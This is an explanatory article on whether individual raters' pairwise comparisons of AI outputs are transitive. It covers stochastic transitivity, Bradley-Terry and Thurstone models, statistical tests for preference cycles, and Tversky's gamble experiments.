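# Are individual people's comparisons of AI outputs transitive?

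## What does it mean for a rater's choices to be transitive?

Pairwise comparison is a common way to collect human judgments of AI outputs. A person, usually called a rater, reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Developers use these choices to rank chatbots on public leaderboards and to train new models to give responses that people like. Both uses convert the choices into scores, which normally means assuming that the choices are transitive. A rater's choices are transitive if, whenever the rater prefers A to B and B to C, the rater also prefers A to C.

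Suppose a rater asks three chatbots to explain inflation to a twelve-year-old. Answer A is accurate and a little dry, B is chattier and has a good example, and C is very short. Comparing them in pairs, she picks A over B and B over C. Most people would expect her to pick A over C. If she picks C instead, her choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the answers agrees with all three choices, because she has rejected each answer in favour of another.

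Asking a rater to score each response out of five would avoid intransitivity on paper, because scores cannot form a cycle. A rater who gives A five points, B four and C three has ranked them, whatever she would have chosen when comparing them side by side. Developers collect pairwise comparisons anyway, because scores have problems of their own. A rater who sees one response at a time has nothing to compare it with, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) notes that this makes subtle differences hard to distinguish. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), which deals with search results rather than chatbot answers, says that assessors agree with each other better when they judge pairs. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* also lists intransitivity among the drawbacks of comparative feedback, along with a tendency to amplify unimportant differences in tone or style.

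Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner. Early work on language models used an eight-point scale for this, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developers reduced each answer to a binary signal of which response won before training on it.

### Fixed preferences and varying choices

The definition above is enough for a rater whose preferences never change. Three answers make three pairs, and there are eight ways to choose a winner in each. Six of the eight match a ranking and the other two are cycles. The share that matches a ranking shrinks as the list grows. Five answers make ten pairs and 1,024 possible sets of choices, of which only 120 match a ranking. If a rater's choices match no ranking, numerical scores can't represent them either. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* that real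 numbers are themselves transitively ordered, so any account of preference in terms of numerical utility requires transitivity.

Real raters, though, may well switch their choice when they see the same two answers again days later, particularly if the answers are close in quality. The psychologist Amos Tversky, whose 1969 paper on intransitive preferences is the starting point for most later experiments, attributed this to momentary fluctuation in how people evaluate things, and concluded that preference should be defined probabilistically. Without probabilities, a single cycle is hard to interpret because it might be a slip. Even someone who has no preferences and flips a coin for each of the three pairs will produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

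Let p(A,B) be the probability that a rater, asked to compare A and B, chooses A. She has to pick one of the two, so p(B,A) is 1 − p(A,B). A value near 1/2 can mean that she is torn, does not care, or cannot tell the answers apart, and a forced choice gives her no way to say which.

There are three standard ways to extend transitivity to these probabilities. Each applies when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2, meaning that the rater leans toward A over B and toward B over C, or is evenly split. They differ in how large p(A,C) must then be. The last column gives an example with p(A,B) = 0.7 and p(B,C) = 0.6.

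| Condition | What p(A,C) must be | With 0.7 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) | at least 1/2 | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) | at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C) | at least 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) | at least the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C) | at least 0.7 |

Anyone who satisfies SST also satisfies MST, and anyone who satisfies MST also satisfies WST, because the larger of the two probabilities is at least as big as the smaller, and both are at least 1/2. The reverse does not hold. If the rater in the example picks A over C 65% of the time, she satisfies MST but violates SST. At 55% she satisfies only WST. At 45% she violates all three. She then usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is the probabilistic counterpart of a cycle.

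"Intransitive" can refer to a violation of either the weak or the strong version. A rater who picks A over C 55% of the time still ranks A above B and B above C, but she violates SST, which requires her preference for A over C to be at least as strong as her preferences for A over B and B over C. A rater who picks A over C only 45% of the time doesn't have that order, so she violates the weak version too.

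### Models with one score per response

The usual methods for analysing comparisons assume a good deal more than an order. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each item has a single score s, and the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two scores:

log [ p(A,B) / p(B,A) ] = s(A) − s(B)

Solving for the probability gives

p(A,B) = exp(s(A)) / [ exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) ]

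Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Because the differences add up along a chain, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. In the example, the odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for A over B and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for B over C. Their product is 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5/4.5, or 0.778. Bradley-Terry allows only this value, while SST allows anything from 0.7 to 1. This lets the model fill in the comparison if the rater never compared A with C, but it is a strong assumption about how she chooses.

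The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, with more of a story behind it. Each time the rater reads A, her impression of it is the score s(A) plus a random error from a normal distribution, and she picks whichever response makes the better impression at that moment. If the errors are independent and equally spread out for every response, then

p(A,B) = Φ( s(A) − s(B) )

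where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the unit of the scale is the standard deviation of the difference between two errors. For the same example Thurstone's model gives p(A,C) = 0.782, which for practical purposes is the Bradley-Terry answer.

Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, turns their votes into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. Bradley-Terry is also the standard framework for reward models, programs that learn from people's choices to give any response a numerical score. Developers then use that score to train a chatbot, a procedure that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls the standard approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, lists transitive preferences first among Bradley-Terry's assumptions and says that these assumptions often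 fail in practice.

Both models imply SST because they share the form p(A,B) = F(s(A) − s(B)), where F is a rising function that equals 1/2 at zero. Suppose p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2. Then s(A) is at least s(B), and s(B) is at least s(C). The score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, neither of which is negative, so it is at least as large as each of them. Since F rises with the gap, p(A,C) is at least as large as both p(A,B) and p(B,C), as SST requires. The same argument works for any rising F that equals 1/2 at zero, so it covers any model that has one score per item and the same noise for every pair.

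The converse is false. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives a counterexample with four cars, numbered from most to least comfortable, that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some randomness. The buyer picks car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8. If these probabilities depended only on differences between scores, the gap between 1 and 2 would have to be wider than the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both shows that the gap between 1 and 3 would also have to be wider than the gap between 2 and 4. But the buyer picks 1 over 3 with probability 7/8 and always picks 2 over 4, because those two differ by 12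 kilometres per litre. These choices satisfy SST, but no model based on differences between scores can reproduce them.

The phrase "the same noise for every pair" is doing a lot of work in the argument for SST. Some pairs are plainly harder to compare than others. Two answers that are identical except for one wrong date are easy. A careful essay against a funny poem is not, even if the rater does, on balance, think the essay is better. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, describes a family of models that allow for this by dividing the gap in scores by a number c for the difficulty of the pair:

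p(A,B) = F( [s(A) − s(B)] / c(A,B) )

In the example, with the Bradley-Terry curve as F, p(A,C) is 0.778 as before if all three pairs are equally difficult. If A against C is twice as difficult as the other two pairs, p(A,C) drops to 0.65, which breaks SST but still satisfies MST. If it is four times as difficult, p(A,C) drops to 0.58, which breaks MST as well. In general, the choices satisfy MST when the difficulties behave like distances, so that c(A,C) is never more than c(A,B) + c(B,C). Without this condition, only WST is guaranteed.

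WST is still guaranteed. Dividing a positive number by a large one brings it closer to zero but never below it, so p(A,C) cannot fall below 1/2, however hard the comparison gets. Confusion about some pairs may therefore explain why a rater violates SST, but not why a rater violates WST. Toyoda (2026) warns in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that the output of a one-score model can be difficult to interpret when WST is violated.

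### One rater or many

So far the example has involved one rater and three fixed answers. Much of the data about AI systems is of another kind, and people often draw conclusions about one kind from another. At least three things can go by the name of "human preferences" here:

- One rater's choices between particular answers to one prompt. Here p(A,B) describes how she would choose if she saw the same two answers again and again.
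- One rater's choices between models across many prompts. Here A and B are chatbots, and p(A,B) is the share of prompts on which she picks A's answer.
- Pooled votes, where p(A,B) is the share of all votes, from everyone, that went to A.

Pooled votes can go in a circle when no voter does. Suppose three people rank three chatbots as follows.

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
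| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each chatbot beats one rival and loses to the other by two votes to one, so the pooled probabilities are p(A,B) = 2/3, p(B,C) = 2/3 and p(A,C) = 1/3. These probabilities violate even WST, although every voter sticks to a strict ranking. The effect is usually named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who formalised it in the eighteenth century, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces the observation back to the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull.

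Milder distortions are probably more common than outright cycles. Si looks at an experiment on snacks in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. SST would require the last figure to be at least 84%. The violation could arise because people find chocolate and fruit hard to compare. But exactly the same figures would result if nobody had any difficulty and 58% of people ranked the snacks KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks; 23% ranked them Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's; 16% ranked them Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% ranked them KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's. We can't tell from the pooled shares alone which explanation is right. Even a single share is ambiguous in this way, since a 60% share for A could mean that every rater picks A 60% of the time, or that 60% of raters always pick it and the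 rest never do.

Pooling raters' choices can hide intransitivity as well as create it. Suppose half of all raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, while the other half make the opposite choices. Every pooled probability is then 1/2, which satisfies WST, MST and SST, even though no rater is transitive. So whether a leaderboard contains a cycle is weak evidence about whether the individual raters are transitive.

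The same arithmetic applies to a single rater who judges models across prompts, with the prompts taking the place of the voters. She might rank three models in the order A, B, C when she asks for code, B, C, A when she asks for a letter, and C, A, B when she asks for a recipe. If she asks for each equally often, she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time. Her overall choices form a cycle even though she has a clear ranking on every prompt, because the best model depends on the task.

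Regenwetter and colleagues tell a similar story about a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. He starts to doubt her rationality. But she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and always picks whichever place is closer. Her preferences are transitive each time he asks, but her choice probabilities violate WST.

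Her case matters for raters too. A rater who sees the same three answers to the same prompt repeatedly may care most about accuracy one day and brevity another. Her votes from different days then add up just as different people's votes do, so she can violate WST on a single prompt even if her ranking is transitive at every moment. A model in which people choose this way is called a random preference model, or a mixture model, the term Regenwetter and colleagues prefer. Any statistical test for intransitivity has to account for this possibility.

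## How can a test tell real intransitivity from random error?

Most people who compare AI responses see each pair only once, so a cycle in a rater's choices may be due to random error. We can still calculate how often random error alone would produce a cycle.

Assume that her three choices are independent. The chance of each cycle is then a product of three probabilities:

chance of A over B, B over C, C over A = p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(C,A)

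chance of the reverse cycle = p(B,A) × p(C,B) × p(A,C)

For someone who flips a coin, each product is 1/8, and the two add up to the 25% mentioned earlier. For the Bradley-Terry rater with probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.778, each product is 0.093, so her choices form a circle 18.7% of the time even though she fits the standard model perfectly.

| Rater | p(A,B), p(B,C), p(A,C) | A over B over C over A | Reverse cycle | Total |
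|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Bradley-Terry, close answers | 0.7, 0.6, 0.778 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 18.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, clear differences | 0.9, 0.9, 0.988 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| One fixed order, more slips on A against C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 24.3% | 0.7% | 25% |
| Circular preference, 10% slips | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 72.9% | 0.1% | 73% |

Under SST, the total probability of a cycle is largest when p(A,C) equals the larger of the other two probabilities, which is the lowest value SST allows. If that value is p, the total is p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. Under WST, the total can reach 50%, if the rater is certain about A over B and B over C but equally likely to choose A or C. So a cycle rate above 25%, averaged over many triples, is evidence against SST, and one above 50% is evidence against WST. A lower rate is very little evidence either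 way.

### Which way the cycles go

The two Bradley-Terry rows in the table split evenly between the two directions, and this is no accident. In that model the odds multiply along a chain:

[ p(A,B) / p(B,A) ] × [ p(B,C) / p(C,B) ] = p(A,C) / p(C,A)

Multiplying both sides by all three denominators gives

p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(C,A) = p(B,A) × p(C,B) × p(A,C)

The left side is the chance of one cycle and the right side is the chance of the other. The equality holds for each rater whatever her scores are, so it also holds for a group of raters with different tastes, provided each rater judges all three pairs. Under Thurstone's model the two chances are almost equal, at 9.2% and 9.4% in the example.

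A lopsided split is therefore evidence against Bradley-Terry, even in single-shot data. Out of 60 cycles, we would expect about 30 in each direction, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time. The labels have to mean the same thing in every triple. For example, A could be the shortest answer and C the longest, or each letter could stand for a particular chatbot. If someone assigns the letters at random, the split will be about even whatever the raters do.

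But error alone can produce a lopsided split between the two cycles, so such a split does not show that anyone is intransitive. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes a person whose true ranking is always A, B, C, and who errs 10% of the time on A against B and on B against C, and 30% of the time on A against C. Those errors alone make one cycle turn up 35 times as often as the other (fourth row of the table). An even split doesn't prove transitivity either, because a person could hold both circular preferences equally often.

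### Counting circular triads

With more than three responses, researchers often summarize single-shot data by counting circular triads, which are triples where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed this count in 1940 as a measure of a judge's reliability. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues applied it to language models that rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment.

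Nobody has to inspect the triples one at a time. Suppose a rater compares n responses in every possible pair, and response i wins s(i) of its comparisons. In a triple that isn't circular, exactly one response beats the other two. Response i does this in s(i)[s(i) − 1]/2 triples, so the number of circular triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(i)[s(i) − 1]/2

The largest possible value of T is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient of consistence is

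ζ = 1 − T / T(max)

Kendall's coefficient of consistence, ζ, equals 1 if the choices match a ranking and 0 if they are as circular as possible. If five responses win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, two of the ten triples are circular. The maximum is five, so ζ is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

That score shows less consistency than it may seem to, because someone who compared five responses by flipping a coin would score 0.5 on average. The coin-flipper's average is 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n, where n is the number of responses, so it falls to 0.25 with ten responses and 0.06 with fifty. Coefficients from studies with different numbers of responses are therefore not comparable. The share of triples that are circular is easier to interpret, and it can be estimated without comparing every pair. Pokharel and colleagues show that the share among triples with all three pairs compared is an unbiased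 estimate of the overall share if the pairs are chosen at random.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far a rater's choices are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks the numbers 0 to 101 from largest to smallest, with a single exception. There is one cycle if the exception is that 0 beats 2, but there are 100 if it is that 0 beats 101. In both cases, changing one choice would restore the ranking.

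A useless judge can also get a perfect coefficient. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge who makes up a random ranking for each session and answers according to it will never produce a circular triad. Another judge might give the same circular answers every time. To distinguish the two judges, we have to ask the same questions again.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Repeated choices let us estimate p(A,B) for a single rater. The simplest approach, which Tversky took, is to treat the option she chooses more often in each pair as the one she prefers, then check whether these preferences form a cycle.

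Even when each comparison is repeated, a person's majority choices can form a cycle through random error alone. Suppose someone compares three outputs by flipping a coin, and we ask about each pair an odd number of times so that there are no ties. Each majority is equally likely to go either way, so the majorities form a cycle 25% of the time, whether we ask about each pair 5 times or 5,001. A useful test therefore has to consider how large the majorities are.

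Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne worked out such a test in 1985. It is a likelihood-ratio test, with WST as the null hypothesis. We find the choice probabilities that fit the data best with no restrictions, which are just the observed shares, and then the best-fitting probabilities that satisfy WST. The statistic is twice the log of the ratio between the two likelihoods. If the observed shares satisfy WST already, the statistic is zero and there is nothing to test. If three responses form a cycle, the nearest fit that WST allows moves the smallest majority to an even split. The statistic is then

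D(x) = 2n [ x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2 − 2x) ]

where n is the number of repeats per pair, x is the share of choices in the smallest majority, and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a rater judges each pair 20 times and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A 13 times each. The likelihood-ratio statistic D is then 1.83. This is below 2.71, the critical value for three responses at the 5% level, so we can't rule out random error. If the rater judged each pair 40 times and made each of these choices 26 times, D would be 3.66 and we would reject weak stochastic transitivity.

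The cutoff is 2.71 instead of the usual chi-square value of 3.84 because the best WST fit lies on the edge of the region that WST permits, where the ordinary chi-square table is wrong. Regenwetter and colleagues report that only one of Tversky's violations remained significant when Iverson and Falmagne used the correct distribution, and they also warn against testing only the cycle that looks suspicious. Five responses allow 20 different three-way cycles, so a researcher who tests only the most striking one will get too many false alarms.

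### Does a violation of WST mean intransitive preferences?

Suppose a rater's priorities shift, like those of the adviser choosing where to meet, so that she switches evenly among the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Then p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 2/3. With enough repeats, the Iverson-Falmagne test will reject WST, even though her preferences were never circular at any one moment.

Tversky assumed that a person prefers whichever option in a pair she chooses more often. By that definition, she is intransitive if her majority choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity (WST). Regenwetter and colleagues reject this definition. They argue that a test of WST does not distinguish wanting different things at different times from having incompatible wants at the same time. They also object that WST treats a 50.0001% majority the same as a unanimous one.

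Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the purpose. If the goal is to rank the three answers by this rater's majority choices, the cause of the cycle doesn't matter, because no ranking fits those choices. But these numbers don't justify concluding that her underlying preferences are intransitive.

Regenwetter and colleagues propose testing the random preference model instead. It allows any mixture of orders and still restricts the choice probabilities. Whenever the rater's current order puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C. The first two conditions hold together at least p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1 of the time, so

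p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1

This is the triangle inequality, and it has to hold however we label the three responses. The rater who switches evenly among three orders only just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. A rater who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time comfortably satisfies WST but violates the triangle inequality, because any mixture of orders that produces the first two rates puts A above C at least 80% of the time.

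Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) and the triangle inequalities don't imply each other. With three responses, WST rules out a quarter of the possible combinations of choice probabilities, and the triangle inequalities rule out a third. For up to five responses, the random preference model requires only the triangle inequalities, but for six or more it requires further conditions.

Birnbaum thinks this test fails too, and his counterexamples are hard to answer. The person with a fixed order and error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% has choice probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. No mixture of orders can produce those probabilities, yet this person has only one order and sometimes makes mistakes, which the random preference model doesn't allow for.

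In his other example, by contrast, a person spends a third of the time with the circular preference A over B over C over A, a third with the reverse cycle, and a third with the order A, B, C. The choice probabilities p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) are all 2/3. They satisfy both WST and the triangle inequalities, although the person's preferences are circular two-thirds of the time.

Choice probabilities alone can't distinguish real intransitivity from random error. The rater who switches among three orders will produce a cycle on a third of her passes through the three pairs if she picks a new order for every comparison, but she will never produce one if she keeps the same order for a whole pass. Her choice probabilities are the same in both cases.

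### Asking twice in one session

Birnbaum gets the missing information by presenting every pair at least twice in each session. His true-and-error model assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same during a short session but may change between sessions. If a rater picks A the first time and B the second time in the same session, one of the choices was an error.

Suppose a person judges the same pair of outputs twice, with a chance e of making an error each time. If the errors are independent, she contradicts herself with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18%, or test-retest agreement of 82%, implies an error rate of 10%. Agreement of 70% would imply about 18%. Each pair gets its own error rate, so some comparisons can be harder than others.

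Judging three pairs twice each gives 64 possible sets of answers. The model predicts how often each set occurs from three error rates and the probabilities of eight underlying patterns (six rankings and two cycles). To test transitivity, we set the probabilities of the two cycles to zero and see how much worse the model fits.

The method works because real cycles are more likely to recur than cycles caused by random error. A rater with a circular preference and a 10% error rate will give the same cycle on both passes in 53% of sessions. The rater with one fixed order and error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% on the three comparisons produces that cycle on 24% of single passes, but on both passes in only 6% of sessions.

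All this depends on treating reversals within a session as errors. Birnbaum cites simulations in which the test of transitivity still gave the right answer when true preferences changed during a session. He also argues that the rival triangle-inequality test makes a worse assumption, that repeated choices are independent draws, and he reports strong evidence that they are not.

For AI outputs, memory seems the bigger worry. Most experiments in this literature use simple gambles, which are hard to remember individually when mixed with dozens of others. A rater is more likely to remember a two-page answer about inflation and what she thought of it. If she repeats a mistaken choice because she remembers making it, the mistake will look like a true preference, and a cycle it caused may recur and be counted as real intransitivity.

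### Using response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) also uses how long each choice took. It starts from the problem that the output a rater picks most often may not be the one she prefers on average. Suppose that A strikes her as 8 points better than C on a third of occasions, and as 1 point worse on the rest. A is ahead by 2 points on average, but she picks C two-thirds of the time. WST overlooks such cases because it assumes that noise is symmetric.

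Response times help because people decide faster when the difference is larger, a regularity that psychologists have documented for over a century. In the example, the rare choices of A should be quick and the frequent choices of C slow. The paper proves that a rater prefers A to B on average if

F(B,A)(t) ≤ [ p(A,B) / p(B,A) ] × F(A,B)(t) for every time t

where F(A,B)(t) is the share of her choices of A over B that took no longer than t. Multiplying through by p(B,A) gives a simpler reading. Whatever time limit we set, she must have chosen A within that limit at least as often as B. If she picked A 14 times out of 20, but five of her six choices of B took under two seconds and only three of her choices of A did, then the condition fails and we can't say which she prefers.

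If the condition holds strictly for A over B, B over C and C over A, then A is better on average than B, B than C, and C than A. That can't happen if each response has its own average value, so the preference itself must be circular. The method never gives a result opposite to the majority of choices between two responses, so every cycle it identifies also violates weak stochastic transitivity (WST).

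The test is often inconclusive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied it to two sets of choices between gambles, the first with 12 repeats per pair and the second with 20. The average participant's preferences were identifiable for 57% of choices in the first set and 77% in the second. Preferences were identifiable for every pair in a possible cycle only 21% of the time in the first set and 54% in the second.

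The method also depends heavily on the link between speed and strength of preference. A rater who switches evenly among the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and always takes equally long, would meet the condition on all three pairs and count as intransitive. With long AI answers, much of the recorded time would be reading time, which makes the link less reliable.

### Finding evidence for transitivity

A test that fails to reject WST doesn't show that WST holds, because there may be too few data to detect a violation. This matters for AI ratings, where the practical question is usually whether it is safe to assume an order.

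Bayes factors can provide evidence for a model as well as against it. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used them to analyse choices between gambles made by Meta's Llama language models, and the calculation would be the same for a person's choices. They divided the average probability of the data under weak stochastic transitivity (WST) by the average probability under a model that allows any choice probabilities. They treated a ratio above 3.16 as substantial evidence for WST, a ratio below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. They tested the random preference model in the same way.

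If the unrestricted model treats all combinations of probabilities as equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor can't favor WST by much when there are few responses. With three responses, three-quarters of the combinations satisfy WST, so even perfect data can raise the Bayes factor only to 4/3, well short of 3.16. With five responses, only 120 in 1,024 satisfy it, so the maximum is about 8.5. The result also depends on which models are compared. In a 2005 Bayesian analysis of Tversky's data, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reached the opposite conclusion from Iverson and Falmagne, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that the analysis left out the random preference model.

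Toyoda turns the classical test around, making "WST fails" the null hypothesis. Rejecting it is then positive evidence that WST holds. For three responses, take the observed shares for A over B, B over C, and C over A. In a cycle, all three would be at least 1/2 or all three at most 1/2. The statistic measures how far the data are from the nearer of these:

T = the smaller of (the sum of D over shares below 1/2) and (the sum of D over shares above 1/2)

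Here D is the same function as before, but T is unrelated to the count of circular triads. With more than three responses, we calculate T for every triple and keep the smallest value. We reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if this value exceeds about 4.23 (2.95 at the 10% level and 7.29 at the 1% level). These thresholds apply for any number of responses because a single triple is enough to violate WST.

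Suppose a rater picks A over B 14 times out of 20, B over C 12 times and A over C 16 times. The share for C over A is 0.2, which contributes 7.71. The other two shares contribute 3.29 and 0.81, so T is their sum, 4.10, just under the threshold. The rater's majority choices follow the order A, B, C, but they don't establish WST at the 5% level. With 40 repeats and the same shares, T would be 8.19, enough to establish WST even at the 1% level.

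Toyoda simulated the test 2,000 times per setting, with 3, 10 or 15 items and between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair. The better item in each pair won 55%, 60% or 65% of the time. Power, the chance of correctly confirming WST, generally rose with the number of comparisons and the size of the majorities. For three items and 100 comparisons per pair, a rough calculation gives a power of 5% with 55% majorities, 40% with 60% majorities and a little over 80% with 65% majorities. An earlier test by Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier generally did better at 55%, but it requires every probability to differ from 1/2 by some minimum amount. When Toyoda simulated a rater evenly split on two pairs, that test's false alarm rate rose well above 5%.

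### Testing whether one score is enough

Leaderboards and reward models rely on scores as well as an order, so it is worth testing more than WST. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test whether one score per item can account for the results. Their main test is for graded comparisons, in which the rater says how much better one item is. They find the best-fitting scores, then compare each pair's average observed difference with the difference in its scores. The test statistic is the sum of the squared gaps, with more weight on pairs that were compared more often. Whatever the scores can't explain must be a cyclical component.

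The new test is much more sensitive than counting circular triads because it pools the evidence from all pairs. In a simulation with 30 items, 10 comparisons per pair and a cyclical component built from two triples, the new test detected the misfit 81.8% of the time. The Kendall-Smith count of circular triads detected it 7.8% of the time, barely above the 5% we would expect from false alarms alone.

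Singh and Davidov point out that a cyclical component does not have to produce a cycle. Suppose a rater thinks A is one point better than B, B is one point better than C, and A is only one point better than C. If each answer had a single score, A would be two points better than C. The differences are inconsistent with single scores, but the order is still A, B, C. Singh and Davidov also sketch a version of their method for plain choices, which compares observed shares with fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities. They consider it not fully satisfactory because it doesn't account for each choice being all-or-nothing.

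Their results show that if nobody compares any pair more than once, a test can separate the cyclical component from random error only with outside information, such as the size of the noise or a list of items that are likely to be in cycles.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests SST with a method based on a related paper by the same two statisticians. The test first orders items by their average share of wins. For each triple A, B, C in that order, the SST deficit is the amount by which p(A,C) falls short of the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), or zero if it doesn't. For example, if p(A,B) is 0.7, p(B,C) is 0.6 and p(A,C) is 0.65, the deficit is 0.05. The test statistic is the average deficit over all triples.

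Random variation pushes this average above zero even if SST holds, so the observed value needs a baseline. The researchers fit a rising curve that predicts each choice probability from the gap between the two items' average shares of wins. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve and count how often the deficit is as large as the observed one. They have used the test on language models, which can answer the same question many times. A significant result rules out, at least approximately, a model in which each item has a single score and every pair has the same noise, but a rater with a clear order who finds some pairs harder to compare than others could still produce one.

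### How many repeats does one rater need?

The table below shows roughly how many times a rater must judge each of three pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. The middle column is for the likelihood-ratio test of WST when the rater's majority choices form a cycle, and the last column is for Toyoda's test when they follow an order. The figures are normal approximations that assume all three majorities are the same size and the choices are independent.

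| Size of each majority | Repeats to detect a cycle | Repeats to confirm WST |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 960 | 870 |
| 60% | 240 | 220 |
| 65% | 105 | 95 |
| 70% | 55 | 50 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 |

Detecting a cycle takes at least five repeats of each pair. With four, someone who is certain about two of the pairs and torn on the third has a one in sixteen chance of making the choice that completes the cycle every time, so even a unanimous cycle could easily be random error.

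Tversky's 20 repeats are enough only for strong preferences. AI answers are often close, and if a person prefers the same answer only 60% of the time, a study would need more than 200 repeats per pair. If reading and comparing two answers takes two minutes, one person would need 24 hours to compare three pairs 240 times each, and 10.5 hours to compare them 105 times each. Using five answers instead of three would more than triple the time, because five answers make ten pairs.

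A realistic study of one rater would therefore use a few short answers and repeat each pair about 50 to 100 times. Each pair should appear twice per session over many sessions, so that the true-and-error model can separate slips from changes of mind. Birnbaum used 30 sessions, or 60 judgments of each pair. On the figures above, 60 judgments are enough to detect a cycle with majorities of about 70%, but usually not one with majorities of 60%.

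## What have experiments on human choice found?

Psychologists and economists have looked for cycles in people's choices since the early 1950s. They mostly use gambles, because people can judge a gamble in seconds and the experimenter can play it out for real money. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) lists seven preference experiments from 1953 to 1962, none of which found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity (WST). The most striking cycle Tversky could cite was one Roger Shepard had produced in people's judgments of which tone was higher.

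Tversky designed his options to produce reliable cycles, so we can't infer from his results whether people are transitive in general.

### Tversky's gambles

He used five gambles, each of which pays a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
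| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles in the table differed by 1/24 in the chance of winning, which is hard to see on a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore that difference and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart in the table.

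In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates judged the four neighbouring pairs and the pair a and e three times each. Tversky kept the eight who showed the pattern he was looking for. They came back once a week for five weeks and judged each of the ten pairs 20 times in total. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember.

Tversky reported that six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity (WST), and that five of these violations were significant by his test. One student picked a over c 14 times out of 20, c over e 12 times, and e over a 17 times. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

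Tversky chose these eight students because they showed the pattern, and he never gave the other ten the main test, so six out of eight is not the rate among ordinary students. The pattern also depends on the exact gambles. In a separate session, 13 of 36 new students showed it with the original five gambles. Only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences in probability between adjacent gambles, and 8 did when he cut the differences in prize from 25 cents to 10 cents.

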